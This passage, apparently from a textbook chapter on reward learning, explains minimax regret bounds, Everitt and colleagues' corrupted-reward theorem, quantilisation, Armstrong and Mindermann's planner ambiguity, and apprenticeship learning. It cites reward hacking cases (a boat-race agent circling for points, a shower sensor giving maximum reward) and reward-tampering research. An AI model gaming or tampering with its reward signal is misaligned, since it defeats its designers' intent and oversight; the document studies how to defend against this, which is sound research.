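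The robot can achieve either number but not both. Staying in the hall guarantees a reward of 5 but has a regret of 5 if r is true. Spending five steps in each room has a regret of 2.5 under both functions but guarantees a reward of only 2.5. The ceiling of 1/2 per step is also not always achievable. The earlier two functions, one with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other with 0.1 and 0.2, are a reversed pair, but their best guarantee was only 0.2.

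For the pair r and −r, the mean reward is zero everywhere, so no policy can guarantee more than zero. Every policy's returns under the two functions add up to zero, so the average regret is the same for all policies. For instance, suppose r makes a worth 3 and b worth −1. Always picking a has regrets of 0 under r and 4 under −r, always picking b has regrets of 4 and 0, and tossing a coin has regrets of 2 and 2, so the average is 2 in each case. The average regret is also the same for every policy under r and 1 − r, since returns under that pair always add up to H.

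In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends this to reward functions on different scales by defining proportional regret as regret divided by the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change it. A policy's proportional regrets under r and −r sum to 1 (for example, 0.3 and 0.7), so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

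Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change proportional regret, so the same bound holds if the set contains r and any function of the form b − m·r with m positive. The example with unequal stakes has this form, because multiplying the rewards (10, 0) by −1/10 and adding 1 gives (0, 1). A fair coin has a proportional regret of 1/2 under both functions, and no policy has a lower worst-case proportional regret, although the coin is a poor choice if regret is measured in the original units.

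Turner also studies the case where step 2 fails because the agent receives a correction later. Suppose a supervisor can replace the agent's policy with an optimal one after t steps, and the agent can then return to its starting state from wherever it is within n more steps. The worst-case proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+n), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and t + n = 10, this is about 0.10, well below the 1/2 that applies without correction. The result assumes a supervisor who knows the true reward and can install any policy, which Turner calls unrealistic. Correction may also come too late if the agent must make an irreversible choice early.

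### One good action among many

Suppose exactly one of k actions has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and the data do not show which action is the good one. There are then k possible reward functions, which differ only in how the actions are labelled. If we weight these functions equally, every action has a mean reward of 1/k. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a reward above 1/k, and its worst-case regret is at least 1 − 1/k. Picking an action uniformly at random achieves both bounds. With ten actions, the best guarantee is 0.1 and the minimax regret is 0.9.

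Using only two of the ten reward functions gives a much weaker bound. The mean of the functions that reward actions 1 and 2 gives each of those actions 1/2 and the other eight nothing, which proves only that the guaranteed reward is at most 1/2. This bound is weaker because an algorithm facing just those two possibilities could toss a coin between actions 1 and 2, whereas in the real problem any of the ten actions might be the good one. Using five functions lowers the bound to 1/5, and it reaches 1/10 only when all ten are included.

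Every proof based on a pair of reward functions has this weakness. Given k reward functions, an algorithm can choose one at random and follow an optimal policy for it. With probability 1/k it chooses the true one and has no regret. If M is the largest regret that any of these policies has under any of the k functions, the algorithm's expected regret is at most (1 − 1/k)M. A proof based on a pair therefore cannot establish a lower bound above M/2, and proving that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.9M requires at least ten reward functions.

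Equal weights give the strongest bound for this family because the family is symmetric. Relabelling the actions permutes the weights without changing the bound. Averaging the weights over all relabellings makes them equal, and this cannot weaken the bound, because M is a maximum of linear functions and so its value at the averaged weights is at most the average of its values. The same reasoning applies to less extreme rewards. If the three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 in an unknown order, each has a mean reward of 0.5 under equal weights, so the best guarantee is 0.5.

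### Adding a safe action

Adding a single action whose reward is known can improve the guarantee. If the original two-action case gains a safe action with reward 0.6, the rewards for a, b and the safe action are either (1, 0, 0.6) or (0, 1, 0.6). With equal weights, the mean reward is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), and the best policy for it always takes the safe action. The guaranteed reward is therefore at most 0.6. Since the best return is 1 under both reward functions, the worst-case regret is at least 0.4. Always taking the safe action achieves both bounds, so adding it raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the minimax regret from 0.5 to 0.4.

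The guarantee improves because the algorithm no longer has to choose between a and b, although the data still do not show which is better. The gain can be larger with more unknown actions. With ten, only one of which is good, the guarantee rises from 0.1 to 0.6. With two, a safe action worth less than 0.5 does not help, because tossing a coin between the unknown actions already guarantees 0.5.

The argument from r and 1 − r does not apply here. Reversing (1, 0, 0.6) gives (0, 1, 0.4), which the data rule out because they fix the safe action's reward at 0.6. If the data allowed both functions, the guarantee would again be at most 1/2. The argument therefore works only if the data allow every reward to be reversed at once, and it is not enough that they fail to distinguish a from b.

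The example also needs data that establish the safe action's value of 0.6 without comparing that action with a or b, such as observations from a setting in which neither was available. A person who says that the safe action is better than a reveals that a is the bad action, which removes the uncertainty.

### Yao's principle

Computer scientists call the averaging argument Yao's principle, after Yao's *Probabilistic computations* (1977). For any fixed distribution over inputs, a randomised algorithm's expected loss on its worst input is at least the average loss of the best deterministic algorithm for that distribution. In reward learning, the input is the unknown true reward, the loss is regret and the weights are the distribution.

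*Transpose-free linear algebra* (2026) describes the usual form of such proofs. One constructs a hard distribution of inputs, considers any deterministic algorithm that can make q queries, and shows that the answers still leave enough uncertainty to force an error. The paper is about matrix computations, where increasing q reduces the uncertainty, but increasing q cannot reduce it when reward functions are indistinguishable.

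Numerical analysts used the technique earlier. *High-Dimensional Function Approximation* (2017) traces it to the Soviet mathematician Bakhvalov, and *Sharp bounds for non-adaptive randomized approximation of high-dimensional vectors* (2026) uses the names "Bakhvalov's technique" and "Yao's principle" for the same method. The inequality also holds for infinite sets of inputs, but the two sides are then equal only under further conditions. According to *High-Dimensional Function Approximation*, Peter Mathé showed that in several cases some distribution of inputs makes them equal.

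The hardest distribution depends on what one is measuring. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) notes that Yao's result gives a hard distribution for a given error rate, and proves a stronger theorem in which a single distribution works for a whole range of accuracy levels. A single distribution need not be hardest for both guaranteed reward and regret, as the example with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 showed. Weights that give a good bound on one should therefore be checked before they are used for the other.

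### The radius of information

Numerical analysis has a closely related idea for problems whose answer is a number or a function instead of a policy. An algorithm that integrates a function usually has the function's values at only a few points, and many functions share those values. In *Perspectives on information-based complexity*, Traub and Woźniakowski explain that the algorithm must return the same answer for all of them. Its worst error therefore depends on how widely the correct answers are spread. The radius of information is the radius of the smallest ball containing every correct answer consistent with the data, for the data that make this ball largest. No algorithm can have a smaller worst-case error, and an algorithm that returns the ball's centre achieves this error when a centre exists.

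Traub and Woźniakowski date this kind of research to Andrei Kolmogorov's work in the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. The standard treatment is the 1988 book *Information-Based Complexity* by Traub, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski. *A brief history of information-based complexity* (2009) lists it among the field's main texts.

*Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) introduces the idea with functions on a circle of length 1 whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. Suppose such a function is measured at five equally spaced points and is zero at each. Halfway between two neighbouring points, the nearest measurement is 0.1 away, so the function's value there could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. A function that rises to 0.1 between the points has the same measurements as its negative, and these two functions correspond to r and −r. Estimating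 zero everywhere is off by at most 0.1, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

A similar calculation applies when the aim is to estimate how much better one policy is than another. Lazzati and Metelli simulate a person, Alice, whose true reward makes one policy better than another by 0.39. Under the set of reward functions compatible with six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, is wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate based on an arbitrary reward function from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

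The radius also shows why considering only pairs may give too weak a bound. Any two points at distance 1 fit in a ball of radius 0.5, but three points at distance 1 from one another need a ball of radius about 0.58.

The analogy does not extend to optimising the centre of a set of reward functions. In the two-action case, the centre of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has the smallest worst-case error as an estimate of the reward. But both actions are optimal under it, so a program that optimises it may always pick a, which guarantees no reward. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the centre need not belong to the consistent set. An algorithm that has to output a policy should therefore minimise regret over policies directly.

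### If the policy must be deterministic

Some applications require a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. Both averaging bounds still hold, since a deterministic policy is a special case of a randomised one, but the bounds may no longer be exact. The table compares the two kinds of policy in some one-step tasks.

| Task | Best guarantee, randomised | Best guarantee, deterministic | Minimax regret, randomised | Minimax regret, deterministic |
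|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, one good | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten actions, one good | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two actions and a safe one worth 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Two actions and a safe one worth 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The averaging argument does not show this difference, because once the weights are fixed, some deterministic policy is always optimal for the mean reward. The general reason, given in *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019), is that at least one outcome of an algorithm's random choices must do as well as the average over all of them. Randomising therefore gains nothing against a known distribution of reward functions. It helps only in the worst case, where the true reward may be whichever one is least favourable to the policy. Finding the exact deterministic value requires computing the worst case of each deterministic policy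 and choosing the best, which is easy in a one-step task but may be slow in a long one.

The guarantee also depends on when the random choice is made. An algorithm can toss a coin once during training and then output a policy that always picks a or always picks b. Its guaranteed reward is 1/2 when averaged over the toss, but the finished policy is deterministic and earns nothing on every run if the toss selected the wrong option. A policy that tosses a new coin on each run earns about half the available reward over many runs. When a single finished policy will be judged, the deterministic values in the table therefore apply if the coin is tossed during training, and the randomised values apply if it is tossed on each run.

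In longer tasks, a deterministic policy can sometimes divide its time between actions instead of tossing a coin. If the two-action choice recurs ten times, picking a five times and b five times guarantees 5, the same as tossing a coin. If it recurs three times, the best deterministic guarantee is 1, compared with 1.5 for the coin. In Turner's two-state example, the data do not show which state is worth visiting. Moving back and forth between them loses half the attainable reward, and no policy does better in the worst case. A policy cannot divide its time this way if the first choice is irreversible.

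An equal mixture of actions is not always the best randomised policy. Lazzati and Metelli discuss a one-step task with three actions, worth (1, 0, 0) under one reward function and (1 − Δ, 1, 0) under the other, where Δ is small. They give the minimax regret as Δ and recommend playing the first two actions with equal probability. With Δ = 0.1, always playing the first action has a worst-case regret of 0.1, the lowest of any deterministic policy. But the equal mixture has a regret of 0.5 if the true rewards are (1, 0, 0), because half the time it plays an action worth nothing. The best mixture plays the first action with probability 10/11 and the second with probability 1/11, and has a regret of about 0.091 under either function. No policy can do better, because with weights of 1/11 on (1, 0, 0) and 10/11 on (0.9, 1, 0), no action has a mean reward above 0.909, while the best action under each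 function is worth 1.

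## When nothing ties the data to the true reward

The more reward functions the data leave possible, the less true reward an algorithm can guarantee. In the extreme case, the data rule out no reward function. Everitt and colleagues study this case by assuming that a machine's reward signal may be wrong in any way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) instead assumes that a person may be irrational in any way.

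### A reward signal that may be wrong

A reinforcement learning agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximize the total. This reward may not reflect what the designers want. One program playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then gives the maximum reading.

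In their model, each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C(s, r(s)), where C is a corruption function. C leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent always knows which state it is in and can keep learning for as long as it runs, but it never observes r or C.

They prove that if any r and any C are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each case with a mirrored one.

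1. Take any r and C, and define r′(s) = 1 − r(s) and C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). These are also possible.
2. In the mirrored case the agent observes C′(s, r′(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − r(s))) = C(s, r(s)), the same as before. Every history of states, actions and observed rewards therefore has the same probability in both cases, however the agent learns.
3. The true rewards in the two cases are a reversed pair. As the previous section showed for such pairs, the agent's regret in at least one case is (M − m)/2 or more, where M and m are the highest and lowest returns that any policy could get under r.
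4. Choose r and C to make M − m as large as possible. No policy can have a regret larger than this M − m, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible.

For example, suppose the robot can stay in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes, or in the shower.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if the shower sensor is faulty | True reward in the mirrored case |
|---|---|---|---|
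| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirrored case, the kitchen sensor is faulty instead. Always staying in the shower loses 0.8 per step in the first case and nothing in the second, while splitting time equally between the rooms loses 0.4 in both. The theorem uses a more extreme pair, in which one room is worth 1 and the other 0, so the unavoidable loss is 0.5 per step.

### More than two options

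Reversing the reward is only one way to produce the same observations. A corruption function could ignore the true rewards and always show 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, so the observations are consistent with every possible reward function.

The bound is stronger when there are more rooms. With k rooms, the consistent set includes, for each room, the function that makes that room worth 1 and the others worth 0. Averaging over these k functions, as in the previous section, shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least 1 − 1/k per step. Choosing a room uniformly at random achieves this bound. For any reward function in the set, if the best room is worth b, the average room is worth at least b/k, so the regret per step is at most b(1 − 1/k), which is at most 1 − 1/k because b is at most 1.

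The worst policy has a regret of 1 per step, so the factor of one half is exact for two rooms but too low for more. With ten rooms, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.5 on regret, while the true minimum is 0.9.

Guaranteed reward cannot distinguish between policies here. The consistent set includes the function that makes every room worthless, so every policy's guarantee is 0.

Turner shows that a similar result can hold even when the set does not contain every reward function. His lower bound of 1/2 on worst-case proportional regret, the share of the attainable range that a policy loses, applies whenever the agent has a real choice and the set contains all reward functions with values in some interval, which can be narrow. Suppose the kitchen is worth between 0.4 and 1, and the shower between 0 and 0.6. Both could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so no policy has a worst-case proportional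 regret below 1/2. But a robot that always stays in the kitchen loses at most 0.2 per step, which may be acceptable.

### People of unknown rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that tries to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour without knowing her planner, the map from her reward function to her behaviour. They assume that the robot knows exactly what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function.

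Every reward function is compatible with any behaviour under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always produce the observed behaviour. A woman who always eats the muffin may love muffins, or she may hate them and have a planner that makes her eat them anyway. Every reward function is therefore consistent with the data, so the bound of Everitt and colleagues applies.

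More observation does not help, because the robot already knows everything she would do. This ambiguity is worse than the kind that remains when an expert's planner is known, because observing the expert in different environments can reduce that kind. Asking her what she likes doesn't solve the problem either, since her answer is also behaviour, and a planner could make her say she likes what she hates.

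### Why simple explanations do not help

A common way around such impossibility results is to assume that simpler explanations are more likely, but the benefit can be small even in ordinary optimisation. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that even when simple functions are more probable, the expected number of points a computable method must check to find a function's maximum still grows in proportion to the total number of points.

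Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of planners and reward functions by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so the shortest program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Three degenerate pairs come very close to this minimum because each consists of the behaviour plus a few short instructions. The table shows them for the muffin eater.

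| Planner | Rewards for muffin, cake, soup | What a robot optimising these rewards serves |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1, 0, 0 | Muffins |
| Takes the worst option | −1, 0, 0 | Anything except muffins |
| Takes the muffin regardless | 0, 0, 0 | Anything |

In longer tasks, the first pair rewards the person for doing whatever she does at each moment. A robot that optimises this reward copies her, including her mistakes. The other two pairs can lead to behaviour far worse than hers.

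Another pair reverses both the true planner and the true reward function. If a planner p turns the reward function R into her behaviour, then a planner that negates its input before applying p turns −R into the same behaviour. The program for this pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes what she wants from its opposite.

How much the extra length matters depends on the prior. If each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely, which would be strong evidence against the reversed pair. But the difference may be smaller than ten bits, and the reversed pair may even be shorter if finding a minimum takes less code than finding a maximum in the chosen programming language.

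Armstrong and Mindermann call their results semi-formal partly because of this dependence on the language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair, making it the simplest explanation. They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can reverse a function or find a maximum. For these languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible and that the reversed pair is about as long as the true one.

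They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that describing a person's biases takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method of deriving preferences from behaviour. These are reasonable grounds, but even if the conjecture is false and the true pair is as short as the degenerate ones, a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish between them.

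Accounting for running time does not seem to help. The planner that takes the muffin whatever the reward is takes no longer to run than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch an argument that the other degenerate pairs can run almost as fast, if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

The argument does not raise the same problem for physics, although physicists face a similar choice when they explain events by laws and initial conditions. They could always propose a "law" that produces the observed history whatever the initial conditions were. But explanations that give the same complete history make the same predictions, so choosing the wrong one does no harm. A robot that learns from a person discards the planner and optimises the reward function, so it matters which planner-reward pair it has chosen.

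### The objection that everything is allowed

The main objection to both theorems is that they exclude all evidence about the true reward. If every corruption function is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true reward, and if every planner is possible, behaviour carries no information about what a person wants. Both papers acknowledge that it is unsurprising that no algorithm can do well under these assumptions. In practice, designers who have tested a sensor know something about how it corrupts the reward, and anyone who has seen a person spit out food knows something about what that person wants.

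The objection is correct if someone uses the theorems to estimate the loss in a real system, but the theorems are more useful for checking claims. A guarantee of low regret for every true reward must assume something about how the data relate to that reward. If the stated assumptions include nothing of this kind, the guarantee is wrong. It then remains to find assumptions that are both believable and strong enough to support the guarantee.

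If the observed reward is never wrong by more than a small amount e, maximising it loses at most 2e of true reward per step. Errors of up to 0.05 would therefore limit the loss to 0.1 per step. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because their examples violate it. In the shower example, the sensor shows 1 when the true reward may be 0.

### A cap on the number of wrong states

Everitt and colleagues instead limit how many states can be corrupt. Designers may have checked some states thoroughly, such as the laboratory where they built the robot. Of the remaining states, called risky, at most q show a wrong reward. To make the task easier, the paper also assumes that the agent can travel between any two states and stay wherever it likes, and that good states are plentiful. For any d between 0 and 1, at most a fraction d of the risky states have a true reward below d, so at least half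 of them have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Even under these assumptions, and with only two corrupt states, the worst-case regret of an agent that maximises expected observed reward can approach 1 − 1/N per step in the long run, where N is the number of risky states. More surprisingly, the same is true of a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward.

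Suppose ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent settles in the one its beliefs favour, say the room showing 1. But the observations would be the same if that room's true reward were 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 had a true reward of 1. Only two rooms would then be corrupt, yet the agent would get 0.9 less at every step than it would in the best room. If it ignored the signal and chose a room at random, it would get 0.45 less on average.

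The result applies to almost every prior, since almost every prior leads the agent to favour a single room after some set of observations. It does not show that the agent does badly on average. If the agent's prior gives the harmful case a probability of one in a million and is right, the agent will usually do well. The result matters to someone unwilling to rely on the prior.

### Choosing at random among well-rated options

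The agent fails in the ten-room example because it always settles in the room its beliefs favour, and that room may be corrupt. Quantilisation avoids this by choosing at random among the options that look good. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes her example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

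In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least d, picks one of them uniformly at random and stays there. Suppose all N states are risky. Since good states are plentiful, the list contains at least (1 − d)N states, and at most q of them are corrupt. The chance of picking a corrupt state is therefore at most q/((1 − d)N). Any other state on the list is worth at least d, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

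d × (1 − q/((1 − d)N)).

A higher threshold raises the reward from a non-corrupt state but shortens the list, which makes choosing a corrupt state more likely. The best threshold is d = 1 − √(q/N), which gives an expected reward of at least (1 − √(q/N))².

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Expected reward is at least | Regret is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
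| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With 1,000 states of which two are corrupt, the quantiliser loses at most 0.09 per step, while the Bayesian agent can lose 0.999. Much of this protection comes from the assumption that good states are plentiful. Under that assumption, the average state is worth more than 1/2, so an agent that ignores the signal and picks a state at random loses less than 1/2. The quantiliser's bound is below 1/2 only if fewer than about 8.6 per cent of the states are corrupt.

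Randomising over actions instead of outcomes can fail. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a true reward of almost 1, and ninety-nine actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it reaches the uncorrupted one half the time.

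For cases where an agent cannot stay in a good state, Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantiliser that chooses among policies that collect their rewards from different states. Its guarantee can be much weaker, because the agent collects little reward while travelling between good states. They also say it is impractical, since it has to estimate the value of every policy that bases its actions only on the current state.

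An experiment tested the simpler idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning and softmax Q-learning are standard methods that maximise the observed reward with some random exploration. The last row is the expected reward of an agent that chooses evenly among the goals and the faulty tile.

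| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

On average, the quantiliser earned far more true reward than Q-learning in almost every setting. But all three thresholds allow the same tiles, so by its definition the quantiliser should have earned about 0.45 with one goal at every threshold. It earned much less at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, which suggests that the program did not choose evenly among those tiles. True reward also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.45, because a run that settles on the faulty tile earns almost nothing.

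In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning strategies. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser could therefore give up about a fifth of the observed score and choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

### Feedback about a state from elsewhere

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the shower's reward only while in the shower, where the sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that can also learn about this reward from other places, for example by asking a person in the kitchen. They call this decoupled feedback.

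In this setting, a corrupt state is one from which the agent may receive false reports, whichever state the reports describe. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if each one is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, more than half the reports are correct, so the agent can follow the majority. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough. Under these conditions, the average regret per step of the Bayesian agent that failed earlier falls to zero.

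The proof bounds the expected time needed to collect all the reports, but the bound can be very large. On a grid with 25 states and four actions, where any state is reachable within five steps on average, the bound is about 330 billion steps. It is this large because the proof uses an agent that moves at random, so a better exploration method might need far less time.

Everitt and colleagues argue that stories and careful human evaluations can meet the condition. Stories can describe almost any situation and are available in many places, and a supervisor can evaluate situations from the safety of a laboratory. Demonstrations may not meet the condition, because a person's action mostly reveals the value of the states they can soon reach. If the robot misreads the person's actions in one state, there may be no other state from which it can correct the mistake.

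The condition also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. If people misjudge showers wherever they are asked, the reports will be consistent but wrong. Without a limit on such errors, the original impossibility result applies again.

Later work keeps the impossibility theorem and looks for other restrictions on corruption. *REALab* (2020) extends the model from rewards to feedback of any kind. In its simulated world, blocks store the agent's feedback, and moving the blocks changes that feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a user's rating of any action the agent asks about. If the true ratings of two actions are 0.7 and 0.4 and tampering adds 5 to each, the first action still rates 0.3 higher. The agent must be able to ask about an action without taking it, because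 otherwise an action that tampers with the ratings could raise its own rating. The theory also assumes that the user understands the environment well enough to rate actions by their long-term effects.

### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their theorem by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's reward function or planner that observation alone cannot establish. These assumptions can be modest. If the muffin eater takes either her best or her worst option, assuming that she does not take the worst is enough to guarantee that serving her muffins has no regret. Without that assumption, she may like muffins most or least, and we cannot determine which from her behaviour.

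People constantly make such assumptions when they judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may have wanted the product, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. Both explanations fit the purchase, so to distinguish them a system needs an assumption about which influences on a choice are legitimate.

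Some of the necessary information might come from how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. She takes the same action in both cases, but her reward functions are exact opposites.

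If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. If Alice were human, we would have to decide which activity in her brain represents winning, and that would require further assumptions.

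## Demonstrations from a competent expert

When people learn rewards from demonstrations, they usually assume that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly optimally for the true reward. If the expert is optimal, copying the expert in the same environment causes no regret, because the expert's policy is optimal under every reward function in the consistent set.

Copying also works if the expert is not optimal. A perfect copy takes each action in each state as often as the expert does, so it earns the same return under every reward function, and its regret equals the expert's.

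### Matching totals instead of actions

An algorithm can guarantee the same return as the expert without copying each action. Suppose an expert cleaner spends six of ten steps in the kitchen and four in the hall, and the reward depends only on the room. A robot that visits the rooms in a different order but spends the same time in each earns the same return, whatever reward each room gives. If the robot spends 6.2 steps in the kitchen and 3.8 in the hall, and each room gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, its return differs from the expert's by at most 0.2.

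Abbeel and Ng generalise this to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as a car's speed or whether it has just hit something. Let μ(π) be the list of average discounted feature totals under a policy π, and let w be the unknown weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The return is w·μ(π), so if the policy's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every allowed w. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy.

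1. Start a list with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, add an optimal policy for those weights to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the listed policies has totals within ε of the expert's. The robot draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each run. The weights found in step 2 may be very different from the true ones, since the algorithm uses them only to find where the totals still differ.

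The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With 64 features, by Abbeel and Ng's formula, about 100,000 demonstrations are enough to come within 10 per cent of the largest possible return with 95 per cent probability. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) lowers this to about 14,000 if other errors are negligible. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

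### Doing better than the expert

Matching the expert's totals also reproduces the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire therefore treat the problem as a game, in which the algorithm chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert. The algorithm maximises

the smallest value, over all allowed w, of w·μ(π) − w·μ(πE).

The extra assumption is that the sign of each feature's weight is known. The designer defines every feature so that more of it is never bad, which makes the weights nonnegative, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an expert driver's feature totals are 3 for speed and 2 for safety, and another policy's are 4 and 2.5. The second policy is better by at least 0.5 under any allowed weights. If speed might be undesirable, the second policy could be worse by 1.

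Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane road. One demonstrator drove fast and hit other cars 1.1 times per second. Feature matching reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while the game method kept the speed and reduced the collisions to 0.5 per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. Feature matching copied this too, but the game method's policy drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. The improvement came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. With no demonstrations, the game method's policy also drove at medium speed without crashing.

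### The ceiling

If the data are consistent with the expert being optimal, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement over the expert. Let r be a reward function in the consistent set under which the expert is optimal. Then J(π; r) ≤ M(r) = J(πE; r) for every policy π, so no policy improves on the expert under r.

The averaging argument gives a more general limit. For reward functions r1, ..., rk in the consistent set and any weights, with mean reward r̄,

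guaranteed improvement on the expert ≤ M(r̄) − J(πE; r̄).

The proof is the same as for guaranteed reward, with improvement on the expert replacing return. For a finite list of reward functions, the minimax theorem shows that the best guaranteed improvement equals the smallest value of the right-hand side over all weights. An algorithm can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the expert is suboptimal under every weighted average of those functions.

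In the driving game, the listed functions are the features themselves. Syed and Schapire point out that a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but that doing this for every feature makes the guaranteed improvement zero. The average of a feature and its negative is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

The ceiling still allows a policy that is never worse than the expert and sometimes better. If the second driver's totals were 4 and 2 instead of 4 and 2.5, this policy would be better whenever speed mattered and equal to the expert when only safety did. Its guaranteed improvement would be zero, but there would be good reason to prefer it.

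### When the expert's choice is no longer available

Copying the expert fails when the environment changes and the expert's actions are no longer possible. Suppose a building has three exits, A, B and C, each worth between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes A until the owner closes it. We can infer from the demonstrations that A is worth at least as much as B or C, but not which of B and C is worth more.

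The consistent set includes the reward functions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the entries are the values of A, B and C. With A closed, these two functions reproduce the original two-action case, so no algorithm can guarantee more than half of the better exit's value, however many demonstrations it has. Choosing between B and C with a coin toss guarantees half, because it earns the average of the two values, which is at least half the larger one. The minimax regret is 1/2, compared with zero before the closure. With ten open exits that the data do not rank, the guaranteed share would fall to a tenth.

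A partial restriction leads to less worst-case regret. Lazzati and Metelli list planning under a constraint as one use of a learned reward, and compare the chosen policy with the best one that satisfies the constraint. If the owner lets the robot use A on at most half its runs, the robot can use A on half of them and toss a coin between B and C on the rest. Its worst-case regret is then 1/4, and averaging over the same two reward functions shows that no allowed policy has less.

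The loss arises because a perfectly optimal expert never reveals her second choice. If she were noisily rational with β = 1, and took A on 40 per cent of runs, B on 36 and C on 24, the robot could infer from these frequencies that B is worth ln 1.5, or 0.41, more than C, and would take B.

### How much change the data can support

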